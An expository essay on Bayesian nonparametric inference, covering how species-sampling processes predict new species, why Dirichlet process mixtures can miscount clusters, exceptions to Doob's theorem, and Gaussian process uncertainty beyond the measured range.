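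Customers enter a restaurant with unlimited tables. When n people are already seated, the next customer joins a table of k people with probability k/(a + n) and starts a new table with probability a/(a + n). The tables are species and the customers are specimens. With a = 1, the first butterfly is certain to be a new species, the second is new with probability 1/2, and the third with probability 1/3. (Statisticians also use the rule to sort measurements into groups, such as fish that hatched in different years.)

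Fisher's series already contained this rule. In his formulas, the expected number of species seen once, divided by N, equals α/(α + N), which is the restaurant's probability of a new table with α in place of a. He reached it by looking for a curve that fitted the butterfly counts.

The rule is awkward because, for a given a, the probability of novelty depends only on n. Two people who use the same a and have each caught 10,000 butterflies would give the same chance that the next one is a new species, even if one has found a single species and the other has found 5,000. In practice, people avoid this by also putting a prior on a, so that a diverse sample raises the estimate of a.

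The Pitman–Yor process builds part of the remedy into the rule. It has a second parameter d, between 0 and 1, and each occupied table gives up d of its weight to the possibility of a new one. A table of k people attracts the next customer with probability (k − d)/(a + n), and with K tables occupied the probability of a new table is

(a + dK)/(a + n)

Every discovery now makes further discoveries more likely. With a = 1 and d = 0.5, the collector who has seen one species in 10,000 butterflies assigns a probability of 0.015% to the next butterfly being a new species, and the collector who has seen 5,000 species assigns 25%. If d is the proportion of known species seen only once, dK is the number of species seen once, and the formula becomes the Good–Turing estimate when a is small. For Corbet's butterflies, d would be 118/620, or 0.19.

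### Three models after 10,000 observations

The table below compares a fixed list of species, all of which the agent has seen, with the two nonparametric models. Both nonparametric models have a = 1, and the Pitman–Yor process has d = 0.5.

| Model | Species expected in 10,000 observations | Unseen mass | New species expected in the next 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list, all seen | The whole list | 0 | 0 |
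| Dirichlet process | 10 | 0.01% | 0.7 |
| Pitman–Yor process | 224 | 1.1% | 93 |

The figure of 10 for the Dirichlet process is the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10,000, which is 9.8. The expected number of species grows with the logarithm of the sample size, so it reaches 20 only after about 270 million observations. Under Pitman–Yor with d = 0.5, it grows with the square root, roughly as 2.26√n − 2 for n observations. The actual number is quite uncertain beforehand, with a standard deviation of about 95 around the expected 224.

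A model with a fixed list of species can still give unseen species some probability. Suppose a field guide lists 700 species and Corbet has caught 620 of them. Laplace's rule, which adds one to the count of each species as it did to the counts of heads and tails, gives the remaining 80 a total probability of 80/9,731, or 0.8%. The parametric agent can therefore expect new species too, but only until it has seen all 700. The unseen mass is then zero, and a 701st species would be a possibility outside the model.

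In the Dirichlet process, the probability of seeing something new also falls towards zero with each observation, but slowly enough that the expected number of future discoveries is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum.

### Where the extra uncertainty is

One might expect a model with unlimited unknowns to be less certain about everything. It isn't. Suppose that before setting out the agent decides to estimate the proportion of butterflies with blue wings, whatever their species. If its prior probability for a blue butterfly is h, and k of the first n are blue, then the Dirichlet process gives a posterior for the proportion of

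Beta(ah + k, a(1 − h) + n − k)

With a = 2 and h = 1/2 this is exactly the posterior for the coin. If p is the posterior mean, the variance is

p(1 − p)/(a + n + 1)

If 3,000 of 10,000 butterflies caught are blue, the standard deviation for the share of blue butterflies is 0.46 percentage points, the same as for the heads probability of a coin that landed heads 3,000 times in 10,000 tosses. This match with the coin holds for any set of species fixed in advance, including sets with members that nobody has caught yet. For such questions, the nonparametric model learns at the parametric rate, with the standard deviation falling as one over the square root of the number of butterflies caught.

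The total probability of the unseen species follows the same formula. In the Dirichlet example, it has a mean of 0.01% and a standard deviation of 0.01%, so the agent's uncertainty about this probability is large relative to its size, but the agent knows that it is tiny.

What the agent has not learned is how that 0.01% divides up. It contains infinitely many species, and the model's beliefs about their relative frequencies are exactly the beliefs it held about all species before the first butterfly. Once we set aside the species already seen, what remains is a copy of the prior on a smaller scale. Each new species moves a piece of the copy into the part that the agent knows about, and leaves another copy behind. (Under Pitman–Yor the remainder changes a little, because the number of species seen so far affects how finely the agent expects it to be divided.)

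Whether this matters depends on the question. An agent predicting the colour of the next butterfly can mostly ignore the remainder. But an agent asked for the total number of species has to answer "infinitely many" before and after the 10,000 observations, because the model allows no other answer.

That answer is false of butterflies, as Fisher knew. He wrote that the total number of species is finite, and treated his series as a good approximation when many species are too rare for the collector to have much chance of catching them. C. B. Williams, the third author of the 1943 paper, worked out how far the approximation could be extended. A light-trap at Rothamsted, an agricultural research station in Hertfordshire, had caught 15,609 moths of 240 species in four years. Collectors had recorded 461 species of the same families in the county and 681 in Britain. Williams estimated that, at the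 trap's rate, it would take over three million insects and nearly a thousand years to reach 461 species, and nearly half a million years to reach 681. The curve would keep rising after that, even though no British species would be left to find.

The permanent expectation of novelty is partly the modeller's assumption, and an agent with a wider model can test it. Suppose the world contains ten species and the agent has seen them all by its 10,000th observation. A Dirichlet process with a = 1 expects about 4.6 more species by the millionth observation and gives only a 1% probability to seeing none. If none appeared, an agent that had thought it equally plausible at the 10,000th observation that the list was complete would now favour the complete list by about a hundred to one. Its unseen mass would be far below what the Dirichlet process prescribes, but not zero, because a sufficiently rare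 eleventh species could have gone unobserved.

### Kinds that nobody can name

Both processes assign a probability to "something new" without specifying what it will be. Zabell asks whether a rational agent can do this. Bayes' rule revises probabilities that the agent already has. A traveller who has never heard of giant pandas has no probability for meeting one, and so apparently has nothing to revise when a panda turns up. Zabell distinguishes this from considering an event and judging it impossible. The traveller had never considered pandas, but may find them plausible after seeing one.

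The English mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed a rule for such cases in 1838. When t kinds are known in advance, the rule adds a category for kinds not yet observed and gives it a probability of 1/(N + t + 1) after N observations. He offered no clear justification, and the extra category looks arbitrary.

Zabell's justification begins by assigning probabilities to patterns instead of sequences of named species. The traveller can't assign a probability to "panda, crow, panda", but can assign one to "the third animal is of the same kind as the first, and the second is different". Such a pattern partitions the observations into groups without naming them. For three observations there are five patterns. Under the restaurant rule with a = 1, "all the same" has probability 1/3, "all different" has 1/6, and each of the three patterns with exactly one matching pair has 1/6. The three one-pair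 patterns are equally probable because they differ only in order. Zabell calls a random partition exchangeable if its probability depends only on how many kinds occur once, how many twice, and so on.

The mathematician J. F. C. Kingman proved in 1978 that such partitions have a structure like the one de Finetti found for sequences. In this structure, called a paintbox, each animal independently receives a colour, and two animals are of the same kind if their colours match exactly. Some colours have positive probability. Any remaining probability is spread so finely over a continuous range of shades that none of those shades comes up twice. By Kingman's theorem, an agent with exchangeable beliefs about partitions reasons as if the colours came from a single paintbox whose probabilities it did not know. In an endless sequence, a new kind therefore either never appears again or appears infinitely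 often.

We still have to choose a prior over paintboxes. Kingman obtained one by starting with a fixed list of t kinds and the prior that adds a/t to the count of each. A kind seen k times then has predictive probability (k + a/t)/(N + a). As t grows to infinity, this tends to k/(N + a), and the total probability of all unseen kinds tends to a/(N + a). This limit is the restaurant rule, which becomes De Morgan's rule when a = 1 and no kinds are known in advance. Zabell concludes that De Morgan's rule is far from arbitrary, because it comes from what he calls the canonical ignorance prior for partitions.

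The part of this about partitions seems right, and it answers the charge that the exercise is incoherent. The claim for one particular prior is weaker. The Pitman–Yor process also satisfies the symmetry, and in the table above it makes a new species about a hundred times as likely. Zabell criticises an older postulate, due to the logician W. E. Johnson, for treating the numbers of kinds seen once or twice as irrelevant to prediction. His example is a die known to favour one face, where the best estimate for any given face depends on the counts for the others. The restaurant rule has the same fault when a is fixed, because its probability of a new kind depends only on N. The symmetry determines the form an agent's beliefs should take, but two agents who both respect it can disagree enormously about how much novelty to expect.

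The model gives the traveller a probability that the next animal is of some new kind, but not a probability that it is black and white or likely to bite. It also assumes that the traveller can tell whether two animals are of the same kind. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap saw that one could start from the relation "belongs to the same species as" without a list of species, though he didn't pursue the idea. But someone who mistakes the male and female of one butterfly species for two species has grouped the animals wrongly, and the model's prior doesn't include the possibility of that mistake.

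### How far ahead

Corbet's proposed second trip was as long as his first. The alternating sum is reliable for trips up to that length, and Eriksson shows that its worst-case mean squared error is then within a factor of two of the best that any method could achieve. Beyond that length it goes badly wrong. For a trip t times as long as the first, the formula becomes

t × 118 − t² × 74 + t³ × 44 − …

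If Corbet had planned to return for four years, so that t = 2, the series would predict minus 188,220 new species if stopped after fourteen terms and 8,388 if stopped after fifteen.

Orlitsky and colleagues stabilize the sum by cutting it off at a random point and averaging over many possible cut-offs, so that its large positive and negative values mostly cancel. They measure a prediction's error relative to the size of the new sample, and prove that the mean square of this error is at most a constant times n^(−1/t). Predictions can therefore be accurate for new samples up to about ln n times as large as the original. They also prove that no method can extend this range by more than a constant factor if it has to work for every set of species frequencies. For Corbet's 9,031 butterflies, ln n is 9.1, and a catch a thousand times larger would raise it only to 16.

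An example shows why distant predictions are so much harder. Suppose that 0.01% of the butterflies in a forest belong to species Corbet has never seen, and that this group is either one species or a thousand equally rare ones. On average, his first trip would include 0.9 specimens from the group, so it could easily include none in either case. On a second trip of the same length, he should expect 0.6 new species from the group if it is one species and 0.9 if it is a thousand, which is a small difference. On a trip a thousand times as long, he would find either one new species or about 600, and he can't tell which from his existing collection.

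Accuracy declines gradually as the trip gets longer. Polyanskiy and Wu, in *Dualizing Le Cam's method for functional estimation* (2019), found that the best achievable mean squared error falls as 1/n for t up to 1, the usual parametric rate, and as n^(−2/(t+1)) for larger t, apart from logarithmic factors. If we ignore those factors, the typical error with 10,000 observations is about 1% of the new sample's size at t = 1 and 10% at t = 3.

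To go further, the agent has to assume something about species too rare to have shown up. The usual assumption is a power law, under which the number of species with frequency above x grows as x^(−d) when x becomes small. Pitman–Yor builds in the same pattern, and Eriksson considers it a reasonable prior in this setting. Favaro and Naulet, in *Near-optimal estimation of the unseen under regularly varying tail populations* (2021), showed how well one can predict under this assumption. Eriksson obtains equally good guarantees from a simpler recipe, which estimates d as the proportion of known species seen only once and predicts

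S × ((1 + t)ᵈ − 1)

new species, where S is the number already seen. For Corbet's butterflies this can be set beside Fisher's series, in which a large catch gains about α ln(1 + t) species.

| Length of return trip | Fisher's series | Power law, d = 0.19 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 94 | 87 |
| 20 years | 325 | 359 |
| 200 years | 625 | 872 |

The two curves nearly agree over the range of the data and diverge beyond it. A Bayesian who adopts either curve can calculate an interval around its prediction, but the interval will not account for the chance that the other curve is correct.

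All of these methods also assume that the order of the catches is irrelevant, which is doubtful for animals. Williams estimated that 15,609 moths caught in a single year would have included about 226 species, whereas the same number spread over four years included 240, because conditions change from year to year and different moths fly. Eriksson tested his methods on messages from a social network, treating the users as species and predicting how many would appear for the first time. Methods that predicted well when the messages were shuffled before being split into past and future did not predict well when the messages were kept in their true order. He suggests a check that Corbet could have made before travelling, which is to treat the first part of the existing record as the whole expedition, predict how many new species appear in the rest, and compare the prediction with the actual count.

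## How many groups are in the data: flexible models that settle on the wrong answer

Unlike the naturalist, who could see which butterflies belonged to the same species, someone who weighs fish from a pond stocked in two different years must infer from the weights alone which fish belong together and how many groups there are. The usual nonparametric tool for this is the Dirichlet process mixture, which combines the restaurant rule with a shape for the distribution of weights in each group. It learns the overall distribution of weights well, but it can get the number of groups wrong no matter how many fish the person weighs.

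### Placing one fish

Gershman and Blei (2012), in *A tutorial on Bayesian nonparametric models*, describe the mixture as a process that generates the data. Each fish joins an existing group or starts a new one, following the restaurant rule. Each new group has a centre drawn from a prior, and each fish's weight is drawn from a bell curve around its group's centre. The agent sees only the weights and uses Bayes' rule to infer the groups.

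Suppose fish in the same group vary around its centre with a standard deviation of 2 grams. The prior for the centres is a bell curve with a mean of 80 grams and a standard deviation of 10, and the parameter a, which controls how readily new groups appear, is 1. The agent has provisionally sorted nine fish into two groups: six in group A, averaging 75 grams, and three in group B, averaging 85. A tenth fish weighs 80 grams. The probability of each option is proportional to its size under the restaurant rule multiplied by its fit, the probability density it gives to a weight of 80 grams.

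| Option for the tenth fish | Size | Fit | Size × fit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join group A | 6/10 | 0.0131 | 0.0079 | 46% |
| Join group B | 3/10 | 0.0175 | 0.0053 | 31% |
| Start a new group | 1/10 | 0.0391 | 0.0039 | 23% |

The fit for group A comes from a bell curve centred just above 75 grams. Its standard deviation is 2.16, slightly more than 2, because the group's centre can't be estimated exactly from six fish. A new group could be centred almost anywhere, so its curve has a standard deviation of 10.2. Group B fits the fish better than group A, but A is more probable because it is twice as large. If the tenth fish had weighed exactly 75 grams, its probability of joining A would have been 97%. Almost all of the remaining 3% would have gone to a new group, even though A fits such a fish about as well as any group could.

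The first nine assignments are uncertain too, and the tenth fish may change them. Ten fish can form groups in 115,975 ways, and twenty fish in about 52 trillion, so no computer can check them all for a sample of realistic size. Software usually uses Gibbs sampling instead. It removes one fish, reassigns it at random with probabilities like those in the table, moves on to the next fish, and repeats this many times. Because the order of arrival does not matter, the sampler can treat every fish as the last to arrive. The share of time it spends on arrangements with three groups approximates the posterior probability of three groups.

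Gershman and Blei applied this method to response times from a decision-making experiment. A sample from the posterior had two main groups and a small third group of unusually fast responses. They warn against interpreting each group as a separate mental process without further experiments.

### One true group

Miller and Harrison (2013), in *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, considered what may be the easiest possible case, in which all the data come from one bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model uses the correct standard deviation, a standard bell-curve prior for the centres, and a = 1. The mixture has infinitely many groups, so only those with data assigned to them are counted. Miller and Harrison proved that the posterior probability of a single group tends to zero as the amount of data grows, when ideally it would tend to one.

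To see why, take one observation x and compare two explanations of it, that it belongs to the main group and that it forms a group of its own. With plenty of data the agent knows the main group's centre well, and the second explanation makes the observation more probable by a factor of

(1/√2) e^(x²/4)

This ratio is 0.71 for an observation at the centre and 1.92 for an observation two standard deviations away. Its average over data from the true bell curve is exactly 1. So individual observations can be evidence for or against a separate group, but on average the fit doesn't penalise adding one.

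The restaurant rule doesn't discourage it either. Among n observations, setting one particular observation apart has only 1/(n − 1) of the prior probability of a single group, but any of the n observations could be the one set apart. In total, a split into one observation and the rest is about as probable as a single group. A separate pair is about half as probable, a separate trio a third, and so on, and the average fit is again 1 for small sets of each size. The odds of two groups against one therefore grow like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, the series behind the Dirichlet process's endless supply of new butterflies. More terms are added as the data accumulate, so the odds grow without limit, though very slowly. Miller and Harrison also give a cruder bound that counts only groups of one observation, which is enough to keep the probability of a single group at or below about 74% in the long run.

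A longer paper by Miller and Harrison (2013), *Inconsistency of Pitman-Yor process mixtures for the number of components*, extends the negative result to many other group shapes, to any true number of groups, and to the Pitman–Yor process. In these cases, the posterior probability of the true number does not tend to one. Miller and Harrison argue that the main cause is the prior on group sizes given the number of groups, rather than the prior's expectation of more groups as the data grow. The prior on sizes favors uneven splits, so splitting off a tiny group carries little penalty. With 1,000 observations in two groups and a = 1, a split into 1 and 999 is about 250 times as probable as a split into 499 and 501, and there is a 39% chance that the smaller group has at most ten members.

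The impala has two subspecies, the common impala and the much rarer black-faced impala, and conservationists want to know how many distinct populations a set of genetic samples contains. Miller and Harrison describe a program, STRUCTURAMA, that estimates this number with a Dirichlet process mixture. Its developers demonstrated it on data from 216 impalas, and biologists have since relied on its counts for organisms from avocados to geckos. When Miller and Harrison simulated data from four groups, the posterior often included a few tiny extra clusters beside the four large ones.

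### The right curve with too many groups

The extra groups persist because they barely affect the overall distribution. If 1% of the fish belonged to a spurious group centred one standard deviation from the main one, the probability of any range of weights would change by less than 0.4 percentage points. That change is undetectable in a small sample, and the spurious groups' shares can keep shrinking as the sample grows. The posterior for the overall distribution can therefore converge on the truth, in many cases at close to the best possible rate, while the count stays wrong. For this reason Miller and Harrison call it a misapplication to count groups with these mixtures, and don't regard the inconsistency as a defect of the mixtures themselves.

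Ascolani (2026), in *Posterior concentration and adaptation of the mixing measure in Dirichlet process mixtures*, measures how small the extra groups are. If the data come from K true groups and the model has their shape right, the fraction of observations outside K main groups shrinks almost as fast as 1/√n. But the number of groups grows in proportion to the logarithm of n, at least when a is fixed and large enough for his proof. For 10,000 fish 1/√n is 1%, and for a million it is 0.1%, so the extra groups can contain more fish in total even as their share of the pond shrinks.

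Ascolani explains this by distinguishing what the data determine from what the prior determines. The data determine the groups' shares to within about 1/√n. Anything that depends on finer detail, including the number of groups, still follows the prior, under which that number grows logarithmically. He concludes that the number of groups is a peculiar summary of an otherwise accurate clustering.

This seems right if the agent wants to sort most of the fish correctly. It could report the large groups and ignore the rest, as many researchers already do. But a rule that discards small groups can also discard a real group that is rare in the sample, as the black-faced impala might be if the sample is badly balanced. Miller and Harrison also object that pruning the small groups abandons the original model, and that it is unclear what other model would justify the result. It is also hard to say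 how much the theorem matters for a sample of ordinary size. *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (2022) points out that other choices, such as the value of a, may matter more at that size.

### Two ways to repair the count

Miller and Harrison held *a* fixed, but in practice most people give it a prior. Ascolani, Lijoi and colleagues (2022), in *Clustering consistency with Dirichlet process mixtures*, showed that this can restore consistency. If the observations all fit into one group, small values of *a* fit best, and the posterior for *a* moves towards zero. With a uniform prior over a bounded range, the posterior mean given a single group is roughly 1/ln *n* after *n* observations, or about 0.14 after a thousand and 0.07 after a million. Each extra group multiplies the prior probability of an arrangement by *a*, so extra groups become steadily less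 probable as *a* shrinks.

The theorem covers groups whose density is positive on a limited interval and zero outside it, such as a flat-topped distribution or a bell curve with its tails cut off. The groups must not overlap. The theorem also requires sufficiently thin tails in the prior for a. In the example with a single flat-topped group, the proof covers any uniform prior from zero to a fixed limit, but it covers an exponential prior only if its mean is at most 1/38. Under the same conditions, fixing a still gives the wrong number of groups.

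Miller and Harrison's own example, in which the data come from a full bell curve, lies outside the theorem. There the penalty for an extra group rises logarithmically, but the odds in favour of one may also rise logarithmically, and Ascolani and colleagues say that the known bounds are too loose to determine which effect is larger. They did prove consistency for bell-curve groups when every observation has exactly the same value, which is an encouraging result for a very special case. *CliPS* (2026), which proposes a method for interpreting clusters, cites this work for a stronger claim than the theorems establish, that Dirichlet process mixtures in general count clusters consistently once a has a prior.

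The other repair is to put a prior directly on the number of groups. The agent assigns a probability to each possible number of groups, and then a prior to the groups' shares. Agostino Nobile proved in 1994 that the posterior then concentrates on the true number under fairly general conditions, provided that the groups have the assumed shape. This model makes tiny groups much less likely in advance. With two groups and a uniform prior over how they divide 1,000 fish, the chance that the smaller has at most ten members is 2%, compared with 39% under the restaurant rule. An unnecessary group therefore either takes a substantial share of the fish, so that the data can provide evidence against it, or is small and has a low prior probability.

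The drawback is that the agent no longer expects an endless supply of new groups, but for the year classes in a pond that seems a reasonable expectation to give up. *Bayesian mixture models (in)consistency for the number of clusters* (2022) recommends such a model when the number of groups is known to be finite, although it notes that the computation can be harder when there are many groups. Miller and Harrison disagree about the computation because they found that a well-designed sampler for one model is nearly identical to a sampler for the other.

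### A slightly wrong shape

Both repairs assume that the agent knows the shape of a group. If that shape is slightly wrong, then under the second repair the posterior probability of any given finite number of groups tends to zero as the agent collects more data. Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020) proved this, under mild conditions, in *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components*. For instance, if the fish in each year class follow a slightly skewed curve, no finite number of bell curves reproduces it exactly, so the agent keeps adding bell curves to improve the approximation.

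A small error in the shape makes little difference in small samples, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that replacing one bell curve with two raises the log-likelihood by an average of 0.001 per observation. The second curve adds three parameters (a centre, a width and a share), and by a standard approximation each carries a penalty of half the natural logarithm of n, the number of observations. With 100 fish, the total gain is 0.1 and the penalty is 6.9, so one curve is better. With 10,000 fish, the gain of 10 is still smaller than the penalty of 13.8. With 100,000 fish, the gain is 100 and the penalty is 17.3, so the posterior overwhelmingly favours two curves. Larger samples add a third and fourth curve in the same way.

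Cai and colleagues tested this on simulated data with between 50 and 10,000 observations. When the data came from one or two bell curves, the posterior concentrated on the correct number of groups. When they came from one or two Laplace distributions, which have a sharper peak and heavier tails, the inferred number kept rising with the sample size. It also rose when only 1% of the observations came from a Laplace distribution and the rest from two bell curves. In gene activity data from 3,008 mouse brain cells, the posterior matched the accepted number of cell types for a subset of 100 cells and moved away from it as the researchers added more.

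This is worse than ordinary overestimation because the posterior looks well behaved at any given sample size. It is concentrated on a few neighbouring numbers, and the agent can't tell from it that a larger sample would concentrate it elsewhere. Setting a maximum number of groups doesn't help, because the posterior then typically concentrates on the maximum. Ascolani and colleagues expect the first repair to fail as well, since their results also require a perfectly specified shape.

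Recent work has mostly confirmed the problem. *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) fitted bell curves to data from two skewed groups, using a standard criterion that penalizes parameters as in the calculation above, and found far more than two groups. It also tried a coarsened posterior, which treats the data as only approximately following the model. This worked when the two groups were equally skewed, but otherwise it still split the more skewed group into too many parts. *On Misspecified Error Distributions in Bayesian Functional Clustering* (2025) considers data in which each observation is a whole curve, such as a year of temperature readings. Researchers commonly assume that the errors at different points along a curve are independent. When this is false, they find too many clusters, especially if each curve has many points. The paper attributes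 the extra clusters to the error model and argues that a more flexible prior on the groups does not address the cause.

If the agent instead lets each group have any shape, a single group with two humps can account for the pond as well as two groups with one hump each, and the agent can't tell from the weights alone which is right. To count groups, it has to assume something about what a group looks like, and with a large sample, even a small mistake in that assumption can lead to the wrong count.

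### Doob's theorem and its exceptions

Miller and Harrison's result is compatible with Doob's theorem. As *Robust Control under Stationary Ambiguity* (2026) states it, the theorem requires little more than independent observations from a distribution fixed by the latent variable, with different values of the latent variable producing different distributions. But its guarantee excludes a set of truths with prior probability zero. A Dirichlet process gives probability zero to every world with a finite number of groups, so the guarantee doesn't cover the single bell curve or any pond with two year classes.

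For a parametric model this exception is usually harmless. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) notes that when there are finitely many parameters and the prior spreads its probability over all their values, the exceptions have zero volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has zero area. With infinitely many parameters there is no standard notion of volume, and the exceptions can form a very large set even for a prior that seems well chosen. The paper credits this result to the statistician David Freedman, who in 1963 studied observations that can fall into infinitely many categories.

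A contrived example shows how such failures can arise. Each observation is the number of tosses a fair coin takes to land heads, which has no upper limit. The agent's prior gives probability 1/2 to a wrong hypothesis, that the coin lands heads a quarter of the time. It divides the other half among versions of the true distribution that rule out runs longer than N tosses, for N = 1, 2, 3, ..., with probabilities proportional to e^(−4ᴺ). These versions get arbitrarily close to the truth as N grows, so every neighbourhood of the truth has some prior probability. But a single run longer than N refutes the version with that limit. Among 1,000 observations the longest run is usually at least ten tosses, and the versions that allow a run that long have a total prior probability of less than about e^(−1,000,000). The data favour them over the wrong hypothesis by a factor of only about e^288. The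 agent therefore becomes almost certain that the coin is biased, and further observations make it more certain.

*On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) reports a theorem that the combinations of truth and prior for which the posterior is consistent are "meagre", meaning topologically negligible. The theorem shows that an agent can't rely on most priors to be safe. But topological size is not probability, and nobody picks a prior arbitrarily from the space of all priors. The ordinary Dirichlet process, for example, is consistent for the overall distribution when *a* is fixed.

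### Failures with ordinary priors

According to *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (Linero, 2026), Diaconis and Freedman published the best-known examples in 1986. One of their papers is about estimating a location, such as an object's true weight from a series of noisy readings, when the error distribution is also unknown.

Suppose an agent weighs the same 80-gram fish many times on a faulty scale, which reads close to 75 grams half the time and close to 85 the other half. The agent assumes that errors are symmetric around zero and gives their distribution a Dirichlet process prior. Its starting guess for that distribution is a Cauchy curve with a half-width of 1 gram, which resembles a bell curve but has much heavier tails. No two readings are identical, so in the Chinese restaurant process every reading starts a new table, and its probability depends only on the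 starting guess. Despite its flexible prior, the agent therefore estimates the weight as if the errors followed a Cauchy curve.

On that assumption, 80 grams is a poor explanation because every reading would be off by 5 grams. A weight of 84.9 grams makes half the readings almost exact and the other half very wrong, but the heavy tails keep such large errors from being too improbable. Compared with 80 grams, it multiplies the probability of each reading by 2.6 on average, or by about 10⁴¹ over 100 readings. A weight of 75.1 grams fits equally well if the readings are evenly divided between the two sides. Otherwise, each extra reading on one side multiplies the odds in favour of that side's weight by about 98. As the majority switches sides, the posterior jumps between the two wrong weights while staying narrow nearly all the time.

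Linero gives a simpler example of the mistake, which he came across while reviewing a paper. An agent gives the distribution of fish weights a Dirichlet process prior centred on a starting guess. It isn't sure how far to trust the guess, so it also puts a prior on the parameter a, the number of imaginary observations the guess counts for. The true distribution is continuous and the agent records the weights precisely, so no two are equal. But distributions drawn from a Dirichlet process put all their probability on separate points, and samples from them usually contain repeats unless a is large. The agent therefore treats the lack of repeats as evidence that a is large, which means trusting the guess over the data.

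What the posterior converges on depends on how quickly the prior on a falls off for large values. With a half-normal prior, which falls off very fast, it converges on the truth. With an exponential prior, it converges on a blend of the truth and the starting guess. If that prior has mean 1, Linero's formula gives a blend of 68% truth and 32% guess. Suppose the fish average 80 grams and the guess was centred on 70. As the agent weighs more fish, it becomes certain of a distribution that averages 76.8 grams, even though it can calculate the average of its own measurements. With a half-Cauchy prior, which falls off slowly, it becomes certain of its original guess.

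Ascolani and colleagues also put a prior on a to correct the number of groups. It helped there because the mixture let fish with different weights share a group, so the data could push a towards zero. In Linero's model every distinct weight is its own group, so the data push a upwards.

Two Bayesian agents who share Linero's model and starting guess but put different priors on a (one half-normal, the other half-Cauchy) can observe the same fish weights forever and become certain of different distributions. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) derives from Doob's theorem that agents with different priors come to agree as they observe the same data, but the theorem allows this exception because the true distribution is continuous and both priors give probability zero to continuous distributions.

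### Schwartz's condition

In 1965 Lorraine Schwartz found a condition that rules out many of these failures. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how fast evidence accumulates against a wrong hypothesis. If the true distribution is P₀ and the hypothesis is P, the divergence is

KL(P₀, P) = E[ln(P₀(x)/P(x))]

where the average is over observations x from P₀. After n observations, the data favour the truth over P by a factor of roughly e^(n × KL). Schwartz's condition is that for every ε > 0, however small, the prior gives some probability to hypotheses whose divergence from the truth is less than ε. These hypotheses lose ground to the truth more slowly than any clearly different distribution does, so they eventually dominate the posterior.

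Giving probability to every neighbourhood of the truth is a weaker requirement, as the coin example shows. A distribution that rules out runs longer than 20 tosses is very close to the true one in the ordinary sense, since such runs occur about once in a million observations. But its divergence is infinite, because a single such run would refute it. Linero's prior fails for a similar reason. Every distribution it can produce gives zero probability to almost all the exact weights a continuous distribution could generate.

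A Dirichlet process mixture avoids this by surrounding every point with a bell curve, so no weight is impossible. It satisfies Schwartz's condition for a wide range of true distributions, which helps explain why it learns the overall curve so reliably. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since Linero's agent with the half-normal prior violates it and still converges on the truth. The condition also depends on the unknown true distribution, so an agent can check it only for classes of distributions it is willing to consider.

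A model can satisfy the condition and still get the number of groups wrong, and Cai and colleagues use the condition in the first step of their proof. Schwartz's theorem implies that the posterior concentrates on distributions ever closer to the true one. If the groups do not have the assumed shape, mixtures of at most ten bell curves, or any other fixed number, cannot come arbitrarily close to the true distribution, so their posterior probability tends to zero. The agent keeps adding groups because it is learning the overall distribution correctly. Its posterior for the number of groups can be narrow at every stage, but that posterior measures only the uncertainty that would remain if every group had the assumed shape. An agent with any doubt about the shape should be less certain of the number than its posterior implies.

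## An unknown curve: confidence near the data and ignorance away from it

A curve can contain detail at any scale, and it continues past the last measurement. Suppose an agent wants to know how the temperature of the pond varies with distance from the bank. Its pole lets it take readings anywhere from 0 to 10 metres out, each with a random error of standard deviation 1 degree. It wants to predict the true temperature at 11 metres.

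A parametric agent might assume that the temperature follows a straight line with two unknown numbers, its height and slope. A nonparametric agent would usually use a Gaussian process, a prior over whole curves. Orbanz and Teh define it as a prior under which the curve's values at any finite set of points have a joint bell-curve distribution. To specify one, the agent chooses an average curve and a covariance function k(x, x′), which describes how strongly the values at points x and x′ vary together.

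### Two predictions at 11 metres

Suppose the covariance between the temperatures at two points is exp(−distance), with distance in metres and temperatures measured from a known average for ponds of this kind. The prior variance at every point is 1. Temperatures 10 centimetres apart have a correlation of 0.90, and those a metre apart have a correlation of 0.37. A Gaussian process with this covariance is called the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which Ghahramani lists with Brownian motion among the familiar examples of Gaussian processes.

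After n readings, the posterior variance of the curve at a point x* is

k(x*, x*) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

The first term, k(x*, x*), is the prior variance at x*, and the rest is how much the readings reduce it. The column k* lists the covariances between the curve's value at x* and its values at the n measured points, and k*ᵀ is the same list as a row. K is the n × n table of covariances between the measured points. σ² is the variance of the noise, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so σ²I adds noise to each reading separately. The exponent −1 means the matrix inverse. For a single reading at 10 metres, K is 1 and k* is e⁻¹, so the variance at 11 metres is 1 − e⁻²/2, or 0.93.

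Once the agent has fixed the covariance and the noise level, its uncertainty depends only on where it took the readings, not on the temperatures it measured.

For the straight line with a flat prior and evenly spread readings, the variance at x is close to (1 + 12(x − 5)²/100)/n, which is 5.32/n at 11 metres. The table gives the standard deviation of each agent's posterior, in degrees.

| Readings between 0 and 10 m | Line, at 5 m | Line, at 11 m | Gaussian process, at 5 m | Gaussian process, at 11 m |
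|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.93 |

Both agents eventually learn the temperature at 5 metres, though the second learns it much more slowly. At 11 metres the second agent learns very little. Its variance there falls from 1 to about 0.91 after 100 readings and 0.87 after 10,000, but never below 1 − e⁻², or about 0.86.

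To see why, take any point x inside the interval. The temperature there has covariance e^(−(11 − x)) with the temperature at 11 metres, which is e⁻¹ times its covariance with the temperature at 10 metres. The difference between the temperature at 11 metres and e⁻¹ times the temperature at 10 metres is therefore uncorrelated with every temperature inside the interval. For jointly bell-shaped quantities, uncorrelated means independent, so readings inside the interval give no information about this difference, and its variance stays at 1 − e⁻². If the water at 10 metres is 2 degrees warmer than average, the agent predicts 0.7 degrees above average at 11 metres and 0.01 at 15.

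The remaining uncertainty is latent spread, but it is easy to reduce, unlike the spread left by the melted coin. With a longer pole, a single noisy reading at 11 metres would cut the variance from 0.86 to 0.46, a larger reduction than unlimited readings closer to the bank could achieve. Young's construction with two locations has the same pattern, and here it appears in a model that people use every day.

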